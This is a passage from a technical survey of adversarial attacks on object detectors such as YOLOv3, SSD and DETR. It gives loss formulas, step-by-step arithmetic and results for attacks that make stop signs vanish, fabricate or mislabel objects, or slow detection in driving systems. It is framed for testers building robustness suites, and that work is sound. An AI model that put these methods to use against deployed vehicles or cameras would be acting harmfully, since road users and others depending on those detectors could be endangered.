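A vanishing attack therefore gives the most weight to the most confident boxes. For example, if raising a pixel's value by one unit would raise the sign's logit by 2 and lower the hedge's by 5, the gradient is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3. This is positive, so the attack lowers the pixel by one step of 0.008. The sign's logit falls by 0.016 and the hedge's rises by 0.04. The hedge's rise is in the wrong direction, but it doesn't harm the attack as long as the hedge's score stays below the confidence threshold.

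The weights change as the attack proceeds. If the sign's weight later falls to 0.2 and the hedge's rises to 0.3, the gradient for the same pixel is 0.2 × 2 − 0.3 × 5 = −1.1. The attack now raises the pixel's value, which lowers the hedge's score again. A vanishing attack therefore keeps targeting the boxes that still have high scores, and it has little left to suppress once all the scores are low.

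Fabrication uses the same weights in the opposite direction, which suits it less well. The first step raises the shared pixel, which pushes the sign's score further up and the hedge's further down. The sign's weight then approaches 1 and stays there, so boxes the detector already reports keep competing with the phantom ones. A loss that rewarded an object in every box, $-\sum_i \log \hat{C}_i$, would have weights of $1-\hat{C}_i$ and would concentrate on the hedge instead. TOG's version still produces phantoms because a real detector has thousands of empty boxes. Ten boxes scoring 0.9 have a combined weight of 9, while 10,000 boxes scoring 0.001 have a combined weight of 10. Many of the empty boxes also lie over parts of the image that hardly affect the real objects, so nothing outweighs them there.

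These weights decide only the direction each pixel moves. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) notes that taking the gradient's sign discards its magnitude. In TOG, a pixel in an empty sky therefore moves by the same 0.008 as one in the middle of the stop sign. AFOG, a later attack on both transformer and convolutional detectors, instead learns which regions of the image are most vulnerable.

Such an attack can work even if the network is only slightly sensitive to each pixel value. To lower the sign's score from 0.9 to 0.1, its logit has to fall by 4.39. If the network responded linearly and each of the image's 519,168 values moved by the full 0.031 in the direction that lowers the logit, an average sensitivity of 0.00027 logits per unit of pixel change would be enough.

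The arithmetic is similar for SSD's background class. If a box has a probability of 0.9 for "person" and 0.1 for "background", and the target is background, the usual cross-entropy loss is again 2.303. Its gradient is 0.9 on the "person" logit and −0.9 on the "background" logit, so descending the loss lowers the "person" logit and raises the "background" logit.

### Any error at all

The untargeted attack climbs the full loss against the real objects:

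$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x'_t} L(x'_t, O(x)))\right]$$

$O(x)$ is the list of true objects in the image. Increasing this loss simultaneously lowers the scores of the boxes responsible for real objects, shifts those boxes, corrupts their class predictions, and raises the scores of boxes that contain no object.

For a box that should contain an object, the objectness loss is $-\ln\hat{C}$, and its gradient with respect to the logit is $\hat{C}-1$. At a score of 0.9, the untargeted attack therefore starts with a gradient of −0.1 on that box, which grows in magnitude only as the score falls. The vanishing attack starts with a gradient of magnitude 0.9 on the same box, nine times as large.

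The formula also treats only one of the sign's three boxes as responsible for the sign and counts the other two as empty, so the attack lowers the first box's score and raises the other two. (YOLOv3's own training instead ignores an extra box if its anchor overlaps the object by more than half.) Whether the sign disappears depends on the net effect of these opposing changes in the particular image.

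The results vary from image to image. Chow and colleagues show four photographs on which they ran the untargeted attack against Faster R-CNN. In three, the detector missed the real objects and reported false ones. In the fourth, a picture of two cats, it reported no objects. Under the vanishing attack, it reported no objects in any of the four.

### What changed between April and July

In April, *TOG* used the full loss for every goal. The switch to the objectness loss in July made no mathematical difference for vanishing on YOLOv3, because the other terms are zero when the target list is empty.

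Fabrication did change between April and July. The April version took the detector's output on the clean image as its target and set $L^* = -L$. The two minus signs cancel, so the update increases the full loss against the clean detections. This is July's untargeted attack with the detector's own output in place of the true objects. Because it also works against the boxes of the real objects, it can leave an image with no detections instead of filling it with false ones, as happened with the two cats. The July version uses an empty list as its target, so its loss pushes every score up.

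Two of the detectors had the same clean mAP on PASCAL VOC in both sets of experiments: 83.43 for YOLOv3 with its usual Darknet53 backbone and 79.83 for SSD512. The table compares their mAP under attack.

| Attack | Did the formula change? | YOLOv3, April | YOLOv3, July | SSD512, April | SSD512, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vanishing | not in effect | 0.31 | 0.32 | 9.90 | 6.23 |
| fabrication | yes | 1.41 | 0.25 | 8.34 | 0.50 |
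| mislabelling, most likely class | no | 4.58 | 3.15 | 2.22 | 2.53 |
| mislabelling, least likely class | no | 1.73 | 2.80 | 0.77 | 1.20 |

The rows with unchanged formulas serve as a rough control. On YOLOv3, mislabelling scores moved by up to 1.4 points, so the 1.2-point drop in the fabrication score may not come from the new loss. On SSD512, the fabrication score fell by 7.8 points, about twice the largest change in the other rows, which was in vanishing. This suggests that the new formula is stronger there. But a low mAP alone doesn't show that an attack fabricates objects, because the April version could also lower it by removing real ones.

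### Changing the names

In a mislabelling attack, only the objects under attack get new names on the target list. The attack descends the full loss against this list:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left[x'_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x'_t} L(x'_t, O^*(x)))\right]$$

At the start, the detector's output already matches the list on which objects exist and where they are, so most of the loss comes from the class names. Suppose the attack is to turn a stop sign into an umbrella, and the box has class probabilities of 0.95 for "stop sign" and 0.01 for "umbrella". YOLOv3 scores each class separately, so the target is 1 for "umbrella" and 0 for every other class. The gradient on each class logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 0.95 for "stop sign" and 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 for "umbrella". Descending the loss therefore lowers the "stop sign" logit and raises the "umbrella"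 logit, with gradients of nearly equal size.

To change an object's label in YOLOv3, an attack needs to raise the score of the target class and lower the score of the original class. Redmon and Farhadi gave YOLOv3 independent classifiers for the classes so that one box could be both a "woman" and a "person". An attack that only raised the score for "umbrella" could therefore leave the box with high scores for both "umbrella" and the original class.

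The objectness and box terms keep the detection in place. If changes to the image lower the sign's objectness score from 0.98 to 0.70, the gradient on its logit goes from −0.02 to −0.30, and the next steps push the score back up more strongly. The box term similarly corrects drift in position or size. Objects that the attacker wants to leave alone, such as the car in the street photograph, stay on the target list with their original classes, so the loss protects them too. DAG's loss contains only class scores, so no term preserves the boxes.

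A mislabelling attack can target any wrong class. To test these attacks systematically, *TOG* uses two rules for choosing the target. The most likely (ML) target is the wrong class with the highest probability in the clean prediction, and the least likely (LL) target is the one with the lowest. In a photograph of a person on a bicycle, SSD300 labelled the person a dog and the bicycle a horse under the ML attack. Under the LL attack, it labelled both as buses with at least 95% confidence.

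An LL target requires a larger change in logits than an ML target. If a detector gives a car a probability of 0.2 of being a truck and 0.001 of being a toaster, the logit for "truck" must rise by 1.39 to reach a probability of 0.5, while that for "toaster" must rise by 6.91. The July experiments support this. Chow and colleagues measured how often an object kept its box but got a wrong label, and how often that label was the target. With LL targets, nearly every object got a wrong label on all five PASCAL VOC detectors, but fewer than 80% got the target label. ML attacks seldom produced a wrong label other than the target.

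LL attacks miss their chosen class more often than ML attacks, but they look stronger when judged by mAP. In July, mAP was lower under the LL attack than under the ML attack for every detector, by between 0.35 and 4.7 points. mAP counts any wrong label as an error, so it doesn't measure whether the attack produced its chosen class. A tester who wants to know whether an attacker could turn a stop sign into one particular other object needs the rate of hits on the target.

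### Ten steps within the budget

For the per-image attacks, *TOG* uses a budget of 0.031, a step of 0.008 and at most ten steps, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. As in the earlier example with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, a pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit at the fourth step, so one that starts at 0.500 stops at 0.531. The other six steps allow for changes of direction. If the gradient for this pixel reverses after the fourth step and stays reversed, the value falls to 0.483 by the end. It does not reach the lower limit of 0.469 because crossing the whole range takes eight steps. Ten steps are therefore enough for any value to reach one of its limits, but not always enough to correct an early move in the wrong direction.

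Four steps would usually be enough to fool an ordinary image classifier. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an undefended ResNet50 with steps of a quarter of the budget, nearly the same ratio as TOG's. The attack needed a median of three steps per image, with half of TOG's budget. A detector is harder to attack because a vanishing attack has to push every box's score below the threshold, whereas an attack on a classifier has to change only one label.

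Some images need far more steps. Doldo and colleagues report that attacks on defended classifiers can need thousands of steps per image, and that at least 1,000 is a long-standing recommendation for measuring robustness. They also found that many runs get stuck on the edge of the budget, where the image alternates between the same two states. The best point lies just outside the budget, each step overshoots, and the projection returns the image to where it was before. Since the next step depends only on the current image, a run that returns to an earlier image will repeat forever. By stopping at the first repetition, they got the same result for every image with up to 96% fewer steps. The same shortcut would work for TOG, which also has a fixed step size and no memory of earlier gradients. It would make runs of a thousand steps more practical for a tester who suspects that ten are too few.

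Using the same step limit for every image also wastes steps on the easy ones. Xu and colleagues estimate beforehand how hard it will be to hide a person in each image, and give the harder images more steps. To get the estimate, they subtract the logarithm of the confidence threshold from the logarithm of the box's score, divide by the length of the score's gradient with respect to the pixels, and correct for curvature. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, this raised the share of successful attacks by up to 5.78% and saved up to 11.42 steps per image on average. But they count an image as a success once a single person disappears, so their estimate covers only the person who is easiest to hide. For TOG's vanishing attack, which aims to remove every object, the hardest object would matter more.

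### One pattern for every image

All of these attacks compute a new change for each image. *TOG* also has a universal version, which computes one pattern, $\eta$, and adds it to every image. The April report trains the pattern for vanishing, and Chow and colleagues mention fabrication as another possible goal.

Training takes images one at a time from a set $\mathcal{D}$. For each image $\tilde{x}$, the algorithm adds the current pattern, finds a further small change $\Delta\eta_t$ that brings the detector closer to missing all objects, and adds this change to the pattern:

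$$\eta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\left(\eta_t + \Delta\eta_t\right)$$

The clip function keeps every value of the pattern within the same budget of 0.031. Training ends when a chosen percentage of the objects in the training images have vanished or after a maximum number of passes through the images. The experiments used 12,800 training images, up to 50 passes and a learning rate of 0.0001.

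That learning rate is 80 times smaller than the step of the per-image attacks. If each update moves a pixel value by 0.0001, it takes 310 updates in the same direction to reach the limit. A change that helps with only a few images therefore tends to cancel out, while one that helps with most images accumulates.

Training the pattern took 8 hours for YOLOv3 with the smaller MobileNetV1 backbone. Adding the finished pattern to an image takes 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for a per-image vanishing attack. The time saved exceeds the training time after about 78,000 images, or 43 minutes of video at 30 frames per second. The per-image attack is too slow for live video at that rate, because a new frame arrives every 0.033 seconds.

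The universal pattern is weaker than an attack computed for each image. On PASCAL VOC, YOLOv3 with the Darknet53 backbone still has an mAP of 14.16 under the universal pattern, while the per-image vanishing attack leaves it with 0.31. Other detectors retain more of their accuracy:

| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP | mAP with universal pattern | Share of clean mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 14.16 | 17% |
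| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 72.51 | 20.44 | 28% |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 31.80 | 41% |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 46.17 | 58% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.89 | 12.73 | 23% |

*TOG* attributes the gap to the universal pattern not being adjusted to each image. Winter and colleagues describe the same trade-off for universal attacks in general. The gap also varies widely between detectors. SSD512 keeps more than half of its accuracy under the universal pattern, so a tester who used only that pattern would judge it much more robust than YOLOv3, although per-image vanishing reduces the accuracy of both to below 10.

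The universal version's scores in the table are white-box results in the terms used here, because training a pattern requires the detector's weights and each pattern was tested on the detector it was trained on. The April report calls the attack black-box because the attacker needs no access to the detector while applying the pattern. A black-box test would use a pattern trained on a different detector. The April report gives only one example image of this, in which a pattern trained on SSD300 also disrupted SSD512 and both versions of YOLOv3.

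Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS) also uses universal patterns. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) credits it with the first demonstration that they work on object detection, although the U-DOS paper that Winter and colleagues cite dates from 2021, a year after TOG. U-DOS originally lowered the probabilities of the object classes and raised that of the background class. Because not all detectors have a background class, the *Resilience* study dropped that part and minimised the summed class confidences of the detections instead. TOG's universal attack avoids the same difficulty on YOLOv3 by using the objectness score.

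## Flooding the filter, shifting boxes and attacking chosen objects

TOG's four goals cover objects that the detector misses, invents or mislabels. A detector can also fail by reporting one object hundreds of times, taking too long to process an image, or putting a box in the wrong place. Some attackers want the detector to report a specific object that isn't there, or can only alter a part of the scene away from their target. A suite's usual scores reflect only some of these failures.

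### Boxes too small to merge

NMS removes duplicates only if they overlap enough, and *Daedalus* exploits this by shrinking the boxes. Suppose two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels lie on the stop sign with their centres 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a limit of 0.5 removes one of them. If both shrink to 40 by 40 pixels around the same centres, they share 800 of the 2,400 pixels they cover together, so their IoU falls to 0.33 and NMS keeps both. At 20 by 20 pixels, they no longer overlap.

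For a single class, the loss is

$$f_3 = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\left(\hat{C}_i \cdot \max(\hat{p}_i) - 1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\hat{b}^w_i\,\hat{b}^h_i}{W H}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over the candidates of that class, and $W$ and $H$ are the width and height of the image. Lowering the first term brings each box's confidence towards 1, so that it passes the confidence threshold. Lowering the second term shrinks the box.

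*Daedalus* also tests a loss that directly lowers the IoU of every pair of boxes. This takes a lot of computation because YOLOv3's 10,647 candidates could form up to 57 million pairs. The pairwise loss took 2,376 seconds per image and the simpler one 1,337, compared with 0.37 seconds for TOG's vanishing attack. When the attack had to halve its initial loss, the simpler version succeeded on all ten test images and the pairwise version on four.

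The attack minimises the size of the perturbation together with the loss, rather than working within a fixed perturbation budget. Requiring the loss to fall by 90% instead of by half made the average distortion about 40 times as large.

YOLOv3's mAP on COCO images fell from 45–59 to 0–17.8, though most settings were tested on only 10 images and the other two on 100. Up to 99.9% of the output boxes were false. Varying the NMS limit between 0.5 and 0.95 made little difference, but NMS removes more boxes at lower limits, so stricter settings below 0.5 might have helped and weren't tested. Soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, did no better on the one image tested. Neither version of NMS affects boxes that don't overlap.

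Both this failure and a vanishing attack bring the mAP close to 0, so the score doesn't distinguish them. A count of missed objects could also mislead. A box of 20 by 20 pixels in the middle of a sign of 100 by 100 has an IoU of only 0.04 with it, so the sign counts as missed even if the detector has output many such boxes. The number of detections per image distinguishes the two cases.

### Slowing the detector down

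Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues turned the flood of boxes into an attack on speed in *Phantom Sponges* (2022). A YOLO detector does the same amount of computation for every image of a given size until it reaches NMS, where the work depends on how many candidates have passed the confidence threshold. Phantom Sponges trains one universal pattern to increase that number, using a weighted sum of three losses:

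$$\lambda_1\,\ell_{\text{objects}} + \lambda_2\,\ell_{\text{area}} + \lambda_3\,\ell_{\text{IoU}}$$

The first term looks only at candidates below the confidence threshold $T$, and adds up how far each one falls short:

$$\ell_{\text{objects}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{i:\ s_i \le T}(T - s_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of all candidates for the altered image, and $s_i$ is candidate $i$'s objectness multiplied by its probability for a chosen class, such as "car". A candidate that passes the threshold drops out of the sum, so unlike in TOG's fabrication attack, boxes the detector already reports don't compete with the phantoms.

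The second term is the average area of the boxes that reach NMS. As in *Daedalus*, smaller boxes overlap less, so each round of NMS removes fewer of them. The third term protects the real detections. For each object the detector found in the clean image, it is 1 minus the highest IoU between that object and any box in the new output.

In the worst case, each round of NMS keeps one box and eliminates no others, so $n$ candidates need $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. That is 3,160 comparisons for 80 candidates and about 184 million for 19,200. Shapira and colleagues call this growth factorial, but it is quadratic. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes it as quadratic above a certain number of boxes.

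The table gives results for the small version of YOLOv5 on 500 driving images not used for training. The budgets are L2 limits on the whole pattern.

| Pattern | Candidates reaching NMS | NMS time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| $\lambda_1 = 0.6$, budget 30 | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| $\lambda_1 = 1$, budget 70 | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

With $\lambda_1 = 1$, the term that protects real objects has no weight. Shapira and colleagues used this setting for their test on video, where the time per frame rose from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds and the rate fell from about 40 frames per second to 16. They call this a 251% increase, but the attacked frames took 2.5 times as long, which is an increase of about 150%. This pattern caused the largest slowdown but also hides most of the objects the detector should find. The pattern that preserved the most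 objects, 77%, lengthened the total time by 45%.

The patterns worked poorly on models they were not trained on. The one trained on YOLOv5 left YOLOv3 with 10 candidates per image, so it caused no slowdown. But YOLOv3 found only 10% of its original objects, so the pattern in effect became a vanishing attack. A tester who measured only time would have recorded it as harmless. When Shapira and colleagues trained one pattern on YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 together, it sent between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates to NMS on each of them.

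The mAP is a poor measure of this kind of attack. The first loss term stops raising a phantom's score once the score passes the threshold, so many phantoms may rank behind the real detections, where they hardly affect the mAP. The mAP falls mainly when the detector misses real objects, which the attack is designed to limit. To detect the slowdown, a tester has to time the detector or count the candidates that enter NMS.

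An existing suite may already contain most of what it needs for a latency attack. *Overload* (2023), a later latency attack, raises the confidence of the boxes. Wang and colleagues altered images once with Overload's loss and once with the detector's ordinary objectness loss, then compared the resulting outputs. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction, was mostly between 0.875 and 0.95. When the class loss replaced the objectness loss, the similarity was between 0 and 0.2. TOG's July fabrication attack increases nearly the same objectness loss, so running it and timing the detector would probably give a fair first test of latency.

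### How much delay matters

Whether such a slowdown does harm depends on the hardware, the settings and the deadline. In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis and colleagues retested Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a successor to Phantom Sponges, and found "very limited negative effects" under realistic conditions. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe the retest in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). It covered 15 YOLO models and seven hardware platforms. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on synthetic boxes and compared the times with the delays applications can tolerate. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, no attack could produce enough boxes to make it take longer than 100 to 500 milliseconds.

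One reason is that each model caps the number of candidates it passes to NMS, at 25,000 for YOLOv5 and 8,000 for YOLOv8. The NMS software accepts up to 30,000, so its limit never takes effect. With NMS on an ordinary processor, an attack on YOLOv5 could reach a delay of two seconds, while one on YOLOv8 stayed below half a second.

These findings are consistent with the original measurements. The 62 milliseconds per frame in the Phantom Sponges test would miss the 33-millisecond deadline of a system running at 30 frames per second, but would meet a deadline of 100 milliseconds. The success of Groundswell, a more recent attack that the survey covers, also depends on the deadline. Its strongest version increased YOLOv5's processing time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds and left 18% of the original detections, while a version that left 64% increased it to 24.0 milliseconds. Only the strongest version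 exceeded the 30-millisecond limit that Groundswell's developers set for a self-driving car.

The survey also corrects one of the retest's conclusions about defences. Monteuuis and colleagues reduced the maximum number of final detections from 300 to 10, and the number of boxes in the output fell to between 6 and 8. But the software applies this limit after NMS, so the smaller output doesn't show that NMS did less computation. Testers need to check whether a limit applies to the boxes entering NMS or leaving it.

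### The right object in the wrong place

Winter and colleagues list ShiftAttack under "other outputs" in their taxonomy because it only shifts the predicted boxes. The object stays in the output with its correct label, so the attack doesn't count as vanishing, fabrication or mislabelling.

An attacker can use NMS to do this without moving any candidate. Suppose one box fits the stop sign exactly and has a score of 0.95, and another lies 30 pixels to the side with a score of 0.60. If both measure 100 by 100 pixels, their IoU is 0.54, and NMS with a limit of 0.5 removes the weaker one. If an attack raises the second score to 0.96, NMS instead keeps the badly placed box and removes the good one.

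NMS also limits how far an attacker can shift a box. The bad box can remove the good one only if their IoU exceeds the NMS threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the good box fits the sign exactly, the surviving box must have an IoU above 0.5 with the sign, so it still counts as correct under PASCAL VOC's rule. SSD's threshold is 0.45, which lets an attacker push the IoU just below 0.5.

This failure can therefore leave the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 unchanged, along with counts of missing, extra and mislabeled objects. It does lower COCO's main score, because the shifted box passes only the first of that score's ten IoU thresholds. A shifted box could matter more than a wrong label for a robot that has to grasp an object or a car that has to estimate how far away an object is.

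### When there is no NMS

Some of these attacks rely on NMS, which detectors such as DETR don't use. Shrinking the boxes no longer keeps more of them in the output, since no later step compares their overlap. Raising the score of a badly placed box doesn't remove the good one, and the detector may report both. Phantom Sponges has no filtering step whose workload it can increase. An attack can still raise the scores of empty slots, but the number of slots is fixed.

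However, the delay can move to the next program in the chain. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three detectors that do not use NMS: the one-stage detectors YOLOv10 and YOLO26, and RT-DETR, a transformer with 300 slots. In a vehicle, a tracker usually receives the detections and follows each object from frame to frame by comparing every new detection with every object it is already following. Phantom detections immediately increase the number of comparisons, and they can add more in later frames if the tracker starts following them.

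TrackFlood's loss rewards both the number of detections above the threshold and the distance between them, because scattered false detections are more likely to become separate tracks. A universal pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels raised RT-DETR's output from 22.8 to 65.4 detections per frame on driving scenes. The tracker's time rose from 3.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the combined time for detector and tracker rose by only 22%, because the detector accounts for most of that time. Another pattern, trained for the same detector with the same pixel limit, produced only 36.8 detections per frame, so the result of a single training run is a poor estimate of the strongest possible attack.

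The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal at every budget. At 8 levels, none of them missed the 33-millisecond deadline when paired with ByteTrack, a common tracker. At 32 levels, which Gu and colleagues treat as a stress test, YOLOv10 with a slower tracker took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. A suite that timed only the detector would have missed this failure, although counting the detections per image would have given a warning.

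### Creating a chosen object

TOG's mislabelling attack needs detected objects to relabel. If an image has no detections, the attack's target list is empty and it becomes a vanishing attack. TOG's fabrication attack works on such an image but doesn't let the attacker choose the classes of the false objects.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, combine the two aims: their attack makes a detector report an object of a chosen class in any image. To create a dog, it starts from a guide image that contains one. The detector computes features for both images, and the attack changes the victim image until its features resemble those of the dog. The loss is

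$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|w_i \cdot (v_i^{adv} - v_i^{g})\right|^2$$

where $v_i^{adv}$ and $v_i^{g}$ are the $i$-th of $F$ feature maps for the altered image and the guide image, and $H$ and $W$ are now the height and width of those maps. The weights $w_i$ separate the dog from the rest of the guide image. Each weight is the product of two factors. One is large for feature maps that raise the detector's score for "dog", and the other is large at positions where the guide image activates the map strongly. Because the loss compares the maps position by position, the phantom should appear where the dog stands in the guide image.

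For comparison, Zhang and colleagues adapted TOG to raise the objectness score and the score of the chosen class together. They attacked 1,000 images from COCO, using eight target classes, and 1,000 driving scenes from BDD100K, using six. The table shows how often the chosen object appeared, in per cent.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv5, COCO | Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | YOLOv5, BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
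| adapted TOG | 17.2 | 0.2 | 60.9 | 0.2 |
| feature attack | 42.1 | 99.8 | 90.5 | 98.3 |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapted TOG fails on YOLOv5 because one output layer produces both the objectness and class scores, and changes that raise one conflict with changes that raise the other. Ordinary mislabelling avoids this conflict because a detected object already has high objectness. But a success rate of 0.2% is surprisingly low for a relative of YOLOv3, which fabrication attacks flood with false objects, so the adapted attack may simply have been weak.

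The feature attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, twice TOG's limit. With a limit of 8 levels, it still succeeded in 96.1% of cases on YOLOv5 but in only 8.0% on Faster R-CNN. The weights also mattered more on Faster R-CNN, where removing them reduced success at 16 levels from 42.1% to 26.3%. Because the attack targets features, its method doesn't depend on NMS, although both detectors in the experiments use it.

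An attack that adds an object of a chosen class would barely change the mAP. If it added a high-confidence false detection of a dog to every COCO image and cut the AP for dogs from 60 to 0, the mAP over 80 classes would fall by only 0.75 points. The number of extra detections would rise by one per image, a much smaller increase than TOG's fabrication attack causes. The relevant score is how often the chosen class appears, so a suite that counts target hits only for mislabelled objects would have to count them for new objects too.

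### Attacking one object through another

In all the attacks described so far, the change may cover the target. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, asked whether an attacker could hide a stop sign from a detector by altering a nearby bench. The attacker could then claim that a sticker on the bench had nothing to do with the sign.

One study tested TOG's vanishing, mislabelling and untargeted attacks on five detectors: the one-stage YOLOv3, SSD and RetinaNet, and the two-stage Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN. Each attack targeted one object in a COCO image but could change only pixels inside the box of another. The two objects were chosen at random from those the detector had identified correctly, and their boxes did not overlap. The attacks ran for up to 200 steps, with 4,000 images drawn for each combination of detector, attack and number of steps. The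 main experiments set no limit on the change to a pixel, so the altered object could look completely different. A limit of 0.05 lowered success only slightly.

Every attack succeeded on some images for each of the five detectors, and vanishing worked more often than mislabelling on all of them. Both worked better on YOLOv3 and SSD than on RetinaNet and the two-stage detectors, which were about equally resistant. The untargeted attack did at least as well as the targeted ones on RetinaNet and the two-stage detectors. The mislabelling figures need some caution, because one of Li and Shafto's examples of a successful mislabelling attack made a person vanish instead.

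Success rose sharply when they chose the objects deliberately. They took targets with a confidence below 0.5 and altered nearby objects that filled more than a quarter of the image. Vanishing and mislabelling then succeeded more than 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. On the other three detectors, the untargeted attack exceeded 60%. Part of this gain comes from choosing easier targets. The detectors counted an object as found at a confidence of 0.3 or higher. Lowering a score to that threshold means reducing the logit by 0.44 from a score of 0.4, compared with 3.79 from a score of 0.95.

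The experiments show that a detector's output for an object depends on pixels well outside its box, especially those nearby. They give weaker evidence that the detector relies on recognising the neighbouring object, as a person might expect a bottle beside a sandwich. In a further test, Li and Shafto altered an arbitrary square next to the target. When the square's sides were more than half the length of the image and it was very close to the target, the vanishing attack succeeded almost every time on YOLOv3 and SSD. After they accounted for size and distance, altering a real object was less effective than altering an arbitrary region for most combinations of detector and attack.

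A missed stop sign would count in the mAP as only one error among all the objects in the test set, and the mAP would not show that the attack left the sign's own pixels untouched. A suite can test a detector against such attacks by restricting the change to a region outside the target's box and reporting the success rate for the chosen target, along with the detector's original confidence in it, the size of the region and the region's distance from the box.

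## Attacks on transformer detectors

Li and Shafto found that a convolutional detector's output for an object depends partly on pixels outside its bounding box. Transformer detectors have this dependence by design, because attention lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly.

### What attention and matching change

DETR's convolutional backbone produces a grid of features, and each cell of the grid becomes a token, a list of numbers describing that part of the image. The encoder then updates every token with information from the others. For token $t$, one unit of this mechanism (an attention head) computes

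$$Z_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{e^{Z_{ts}}}{\sum_r e^{Z_{tr}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\, v_s$$

The network computes the query vector $q_t$, key vector $k_s$ and value vector $v_s$ from the tokens. The query and key have dimension $d$. These queries are different from DETR's object queries, which are its 100 output slots. The logit $Z_{ts}$ measures how relevant token $s$ is to token $t$. The softmax function turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, and the output $o_t$ is the weighted sum of the values. A token on the edge of a stop sign can thus use information from the rest of the sign or from the far side of the street.

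A small patch can disrupt a transformer detector's predictions elsewhere in the image. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) put a visible 64 by 64 pixel patch, covering less than 0.64% of the image, in the top left corner of 100 COCO images. They trained it to attract the attention of all the other tokens. The patch reduced the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-101 backbone from 54.4 to 2.1, excluding boxes mostly inside the patch. A patch trained only on the detector's class loss reduced mAP to 31.8.

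Many newer transformer detectors, such as DINO, use deformable attention instead. Each token reads from only a few points, at positions the network predicts, so a single patch can no longer draw attention from every token.

DETR's training loss matches each object with one slot, so an attack that uses this loss has to repeat the matching at every step. Suppose slot 12 detects the stop sign. As an untargeted attack lowers slot 12's score, slot 40 may become the better match, and the loss then starts to act on slot 40 instead. A vanishing attack avoids this problem because its target list is empty, so there is nothing to match and the target for all 100 slots is "no object".

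### Ordinary attacks already work

Some early studies of image classifiers suggested that transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, found little sign of this resistance in four versions of DETR. On COCO, a single gradient step of 0.03 lowered the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone (DETR-R50) from 42.0 to 32.7. Ten projected gradient steps of the same size, with each pixel value limited to a change of 10 levels in either direction, lowered it to 9.5. Steps of 0.1 lowered it to 7.0. These steps are larger than the whole allowed range of 0.078, so they move almost every pixel value from one limit to the other whenever its gradient changes sign.

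These attacks used only the class loss. Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack for DETR that adds the box losses and takes losses from every decoder layer. After 200 steps, it beat the ten-step attack on two of the four versions with COCO images, but on none with KITTI, a collection of driving scenes.

Nguyen and colleagues had judged DETR more favourably. They attacked seven detectors with EBAD, with full access to each one, and DETR lost the least, only 8% of its mAP. This small loss mostly reflects a weak attack, since the ordinary gradient attack removed about 80% of DETR-R50's mAP with the same pixel budget and number of steps. EBAD is designed mainly to transfer attacks from a group of surrogate models to other detectors.

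### AFOG: a learned map over the perturbation

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, introduced AFOG, short for "attention-focused offensive gradient". Despite the name, AFOG does not act on the detector's attention weights. Its "attention" is a map with a multiplier for each pixel, so the attack also works on detectors without attention, such as YOLOv3. At step $k$ the altered image is

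$$x_k = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left(x + A_k \odot P_k\right)$$

where $P_k$ is the perturbation, $A_k$ is now the map, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The perturbation starts as random noise within the budget of 0.031, and every entry of the map starts at 1. AFOG runs the altered image through the detector and computes a box loss and a class loss against the detector's output on the clean image. It then updates both arrays, using the sign of the gradient for $P$ and a normalized gradient with a learning rate of 0.1 for $A$. It does this ten times.

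The chain rule shows what the map adds. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss for a pixel that is still within the budget, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = A\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = P\,g$$

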